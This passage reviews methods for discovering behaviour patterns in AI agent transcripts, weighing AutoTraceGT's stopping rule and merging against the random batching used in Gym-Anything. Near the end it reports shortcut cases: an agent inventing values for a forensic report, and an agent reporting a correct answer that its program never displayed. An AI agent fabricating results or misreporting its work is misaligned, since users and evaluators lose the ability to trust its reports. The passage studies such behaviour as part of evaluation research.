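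AutoTraceGT stops when fewer than 20% of its decisions about categories in a round are additions, for two rounds in a row. (The formal definition counts additions, but the settings and results in the paper use their share.)

The researchers compared its codebooks with categories that experts had made from failed runs of three benchmarks. A language model judged which categories matched:

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Expert failure modes recovered | AutoTraceGT categories that matched | Failure modes recovered in a single pass |
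|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 100 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| GAIA, research questions | 50 | 73.7% | 63.2% | 54.5% |
| WebShop, online shopping | 50 | 90.9% | 88.9% | 63.6% |

The single pass used the same model but read only as many transcripts as fit into its input at once. Building the codebook in rounds recovered more failure modes on every benchmark. But the exact percentages are hard to interpret. The paper lists 15, 11 and 10 expert categories, and none of AutoTraceGT's recovery rates works out to a whole number of categories on its benchmark, so the rates must be based on different counts.

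AutoTraceGT also found behavior that the experts' lists did not include. In some GAIA runs, the agent announced a new plan but carried on as before. In ALFWorld, the agent sometimes took no valid action when it had to choose one. Two graduate students reviewed all 17 codebook categories that had no match in the experts' lists. They judged every one to be real behavior and agreed that 14 were related to failure.

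Lu and colleagues also compared codebooks with ordinary clustering for predicting failure. They used k-means to sort the first half of each transcript into one of ten groups, then trained a classifier on the groups. The classifier did clearly better with GPT-5-mini's codebook categories than with the groups on a web-browsing benchmark, about equally well on software repair, and worse on customer service. The codebook therefore didn't consistently improve on k-means, though ten clusters may be too few for a fair comparison.

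### Stopping before rare behavior appears

AutoTraceGT's stopping rule favors common behavior. Suppose the system makes ten decisions about categories in each round, and one of them adds a category. The system stops after two such rounds because the share of additions is only 10%, even though it found something new in both. In 12 runs on software-repair transcripts, the final share of additions had a median of 5.6% and a maximum of 16.7%.

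The rule can also end the search before rare behaviors appear. With GPT-5-mini, a complete codebook took between three and six batches, or 90 to 180 transcripts out of about 2,000. If a behavior occurs in 1% of runs, there is a 40% chance that none of 90 transcripts contains it. If it occurs in 0.1% of runs, the chance of seeing it even in 180 transcripts is only about 16%. A codebook costs less than $2 with this model, so an analyst could afford to continue well past the stopping point.

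The comparison with the experts is a weak test of this risk because the system had little opportunity to stop too soon. At 30 transcripts per batch, two rounds would use all 50 runs from GAIA or WebShop.

Merging categories can also hide rare behavior. AutoTraceGT's instructions favor merging a new category with an existing one when the two are compatible. When Lu and colleagues gave adding and merging equal weight in one test, the codebook had 26 categories instead of 20, though the average share of additions rose only from 12.5% to 12.9%. They found the two codebooks very similar overall, but some of the six extra categories could still be important.

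The category for failed edits in the software-repair codebook grew from 9 examples to 84 by the tenth version and absorbed ten proposed categories, including edits to the wrong file and edits that duplicated code. Merging them shortens the list, but an analyst might want to count edits to the wrong file separately, especially if the agent had no permission to change that file.

AutoTraceGT does partly protect rare cases. It may create a category with a single example if it marks the category as thin, and it lists labels that fit no category instead of forcing them into one. Every category also links back to the transcripts, so a person can reread the merged examples. Lu and colleagues tried choosing new transcripts based on the current codebook instead of at random. This left fewer categories with only a few examples but took longer to reach the stopping point, and they kept random sampling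 as the default. The slower method may be worth the extra time for someone interested in rare behavior.

### Recurring patterns in random batches

*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) used a simpler process for 2,981 runs in which Gemini 3 Flash operated ordinary computer programs. The agent passed 701 and failed 2,280. A language model first summarized each run without access to the pass or fail result. The researchers then shuffled the summaries into random batches, and a model looked for recurring patterns in each batch. A final step merged the results into 15 patterns, and a model checked which of them occurred in each run.

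This process includes every run, so it has no stopping rule. But it can miss rare behaviors, because the prompt asks for recurring patterns and the shuffling can separate similar runs. With batches of 50, for example, five runs that share an unusual behavior have an 84% chance of landing in five different batches. No batch would then contain more than one example, so the behavior would not appear to recur. Grouping similar summaries before making the batches would help keep such runs together.

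Shuffling mixes runs from different programs so that the patterns describe the agent's general habits. The researchers also told the model not to mention software names or other terms specific to one application. Both choices make sense for a general summary, but they make it harder to find a problem that occurs in only one program.

The patterns differed in frequency between passed and failed runs. In failed runs, the agent spent an average of 78% of its steps repeating actions that had not worked, compared with 39% in passed runs. It checked its work at least once in 91% of passed runs and 70% of failed ones. Login failures or unreachable services accounted for 23% of steps in failed runs and 4% in passed ones.

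These differences don't show that checking causes success or that retrying causes failure. Hard tasks give an agent more reasons to retry and fewer results to check, and an agent that can't log in will probably fail whatever its strategy. Comparing passed and failed runs of the same task would remove much of the influence of differences between tasks.

Aggarwal and colleagues found some rare shortcuts by using a separate checklist to check whether the agent had used the intended program and done the work properly. It flagged 21 runs, or about 1.5% of those with high scores, and 15 of the flags were correct. In one of these runs, the agent invented values for a forensic report instead of copying the ones on the screen. In another, it entered a wrong number into a statistics program but reported the correct answer, which the program had never displayed.

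The 15 correct flags are 0.5% of all the runs, so random batches could easily have scattered these cases. The checklist could find them because the researchers had already thought to check for shortcuts. To find behavior that nobody has listed, an analyst could add a "none of these" option when matching runs to the 15 patterns, then read the steps assigned to it.
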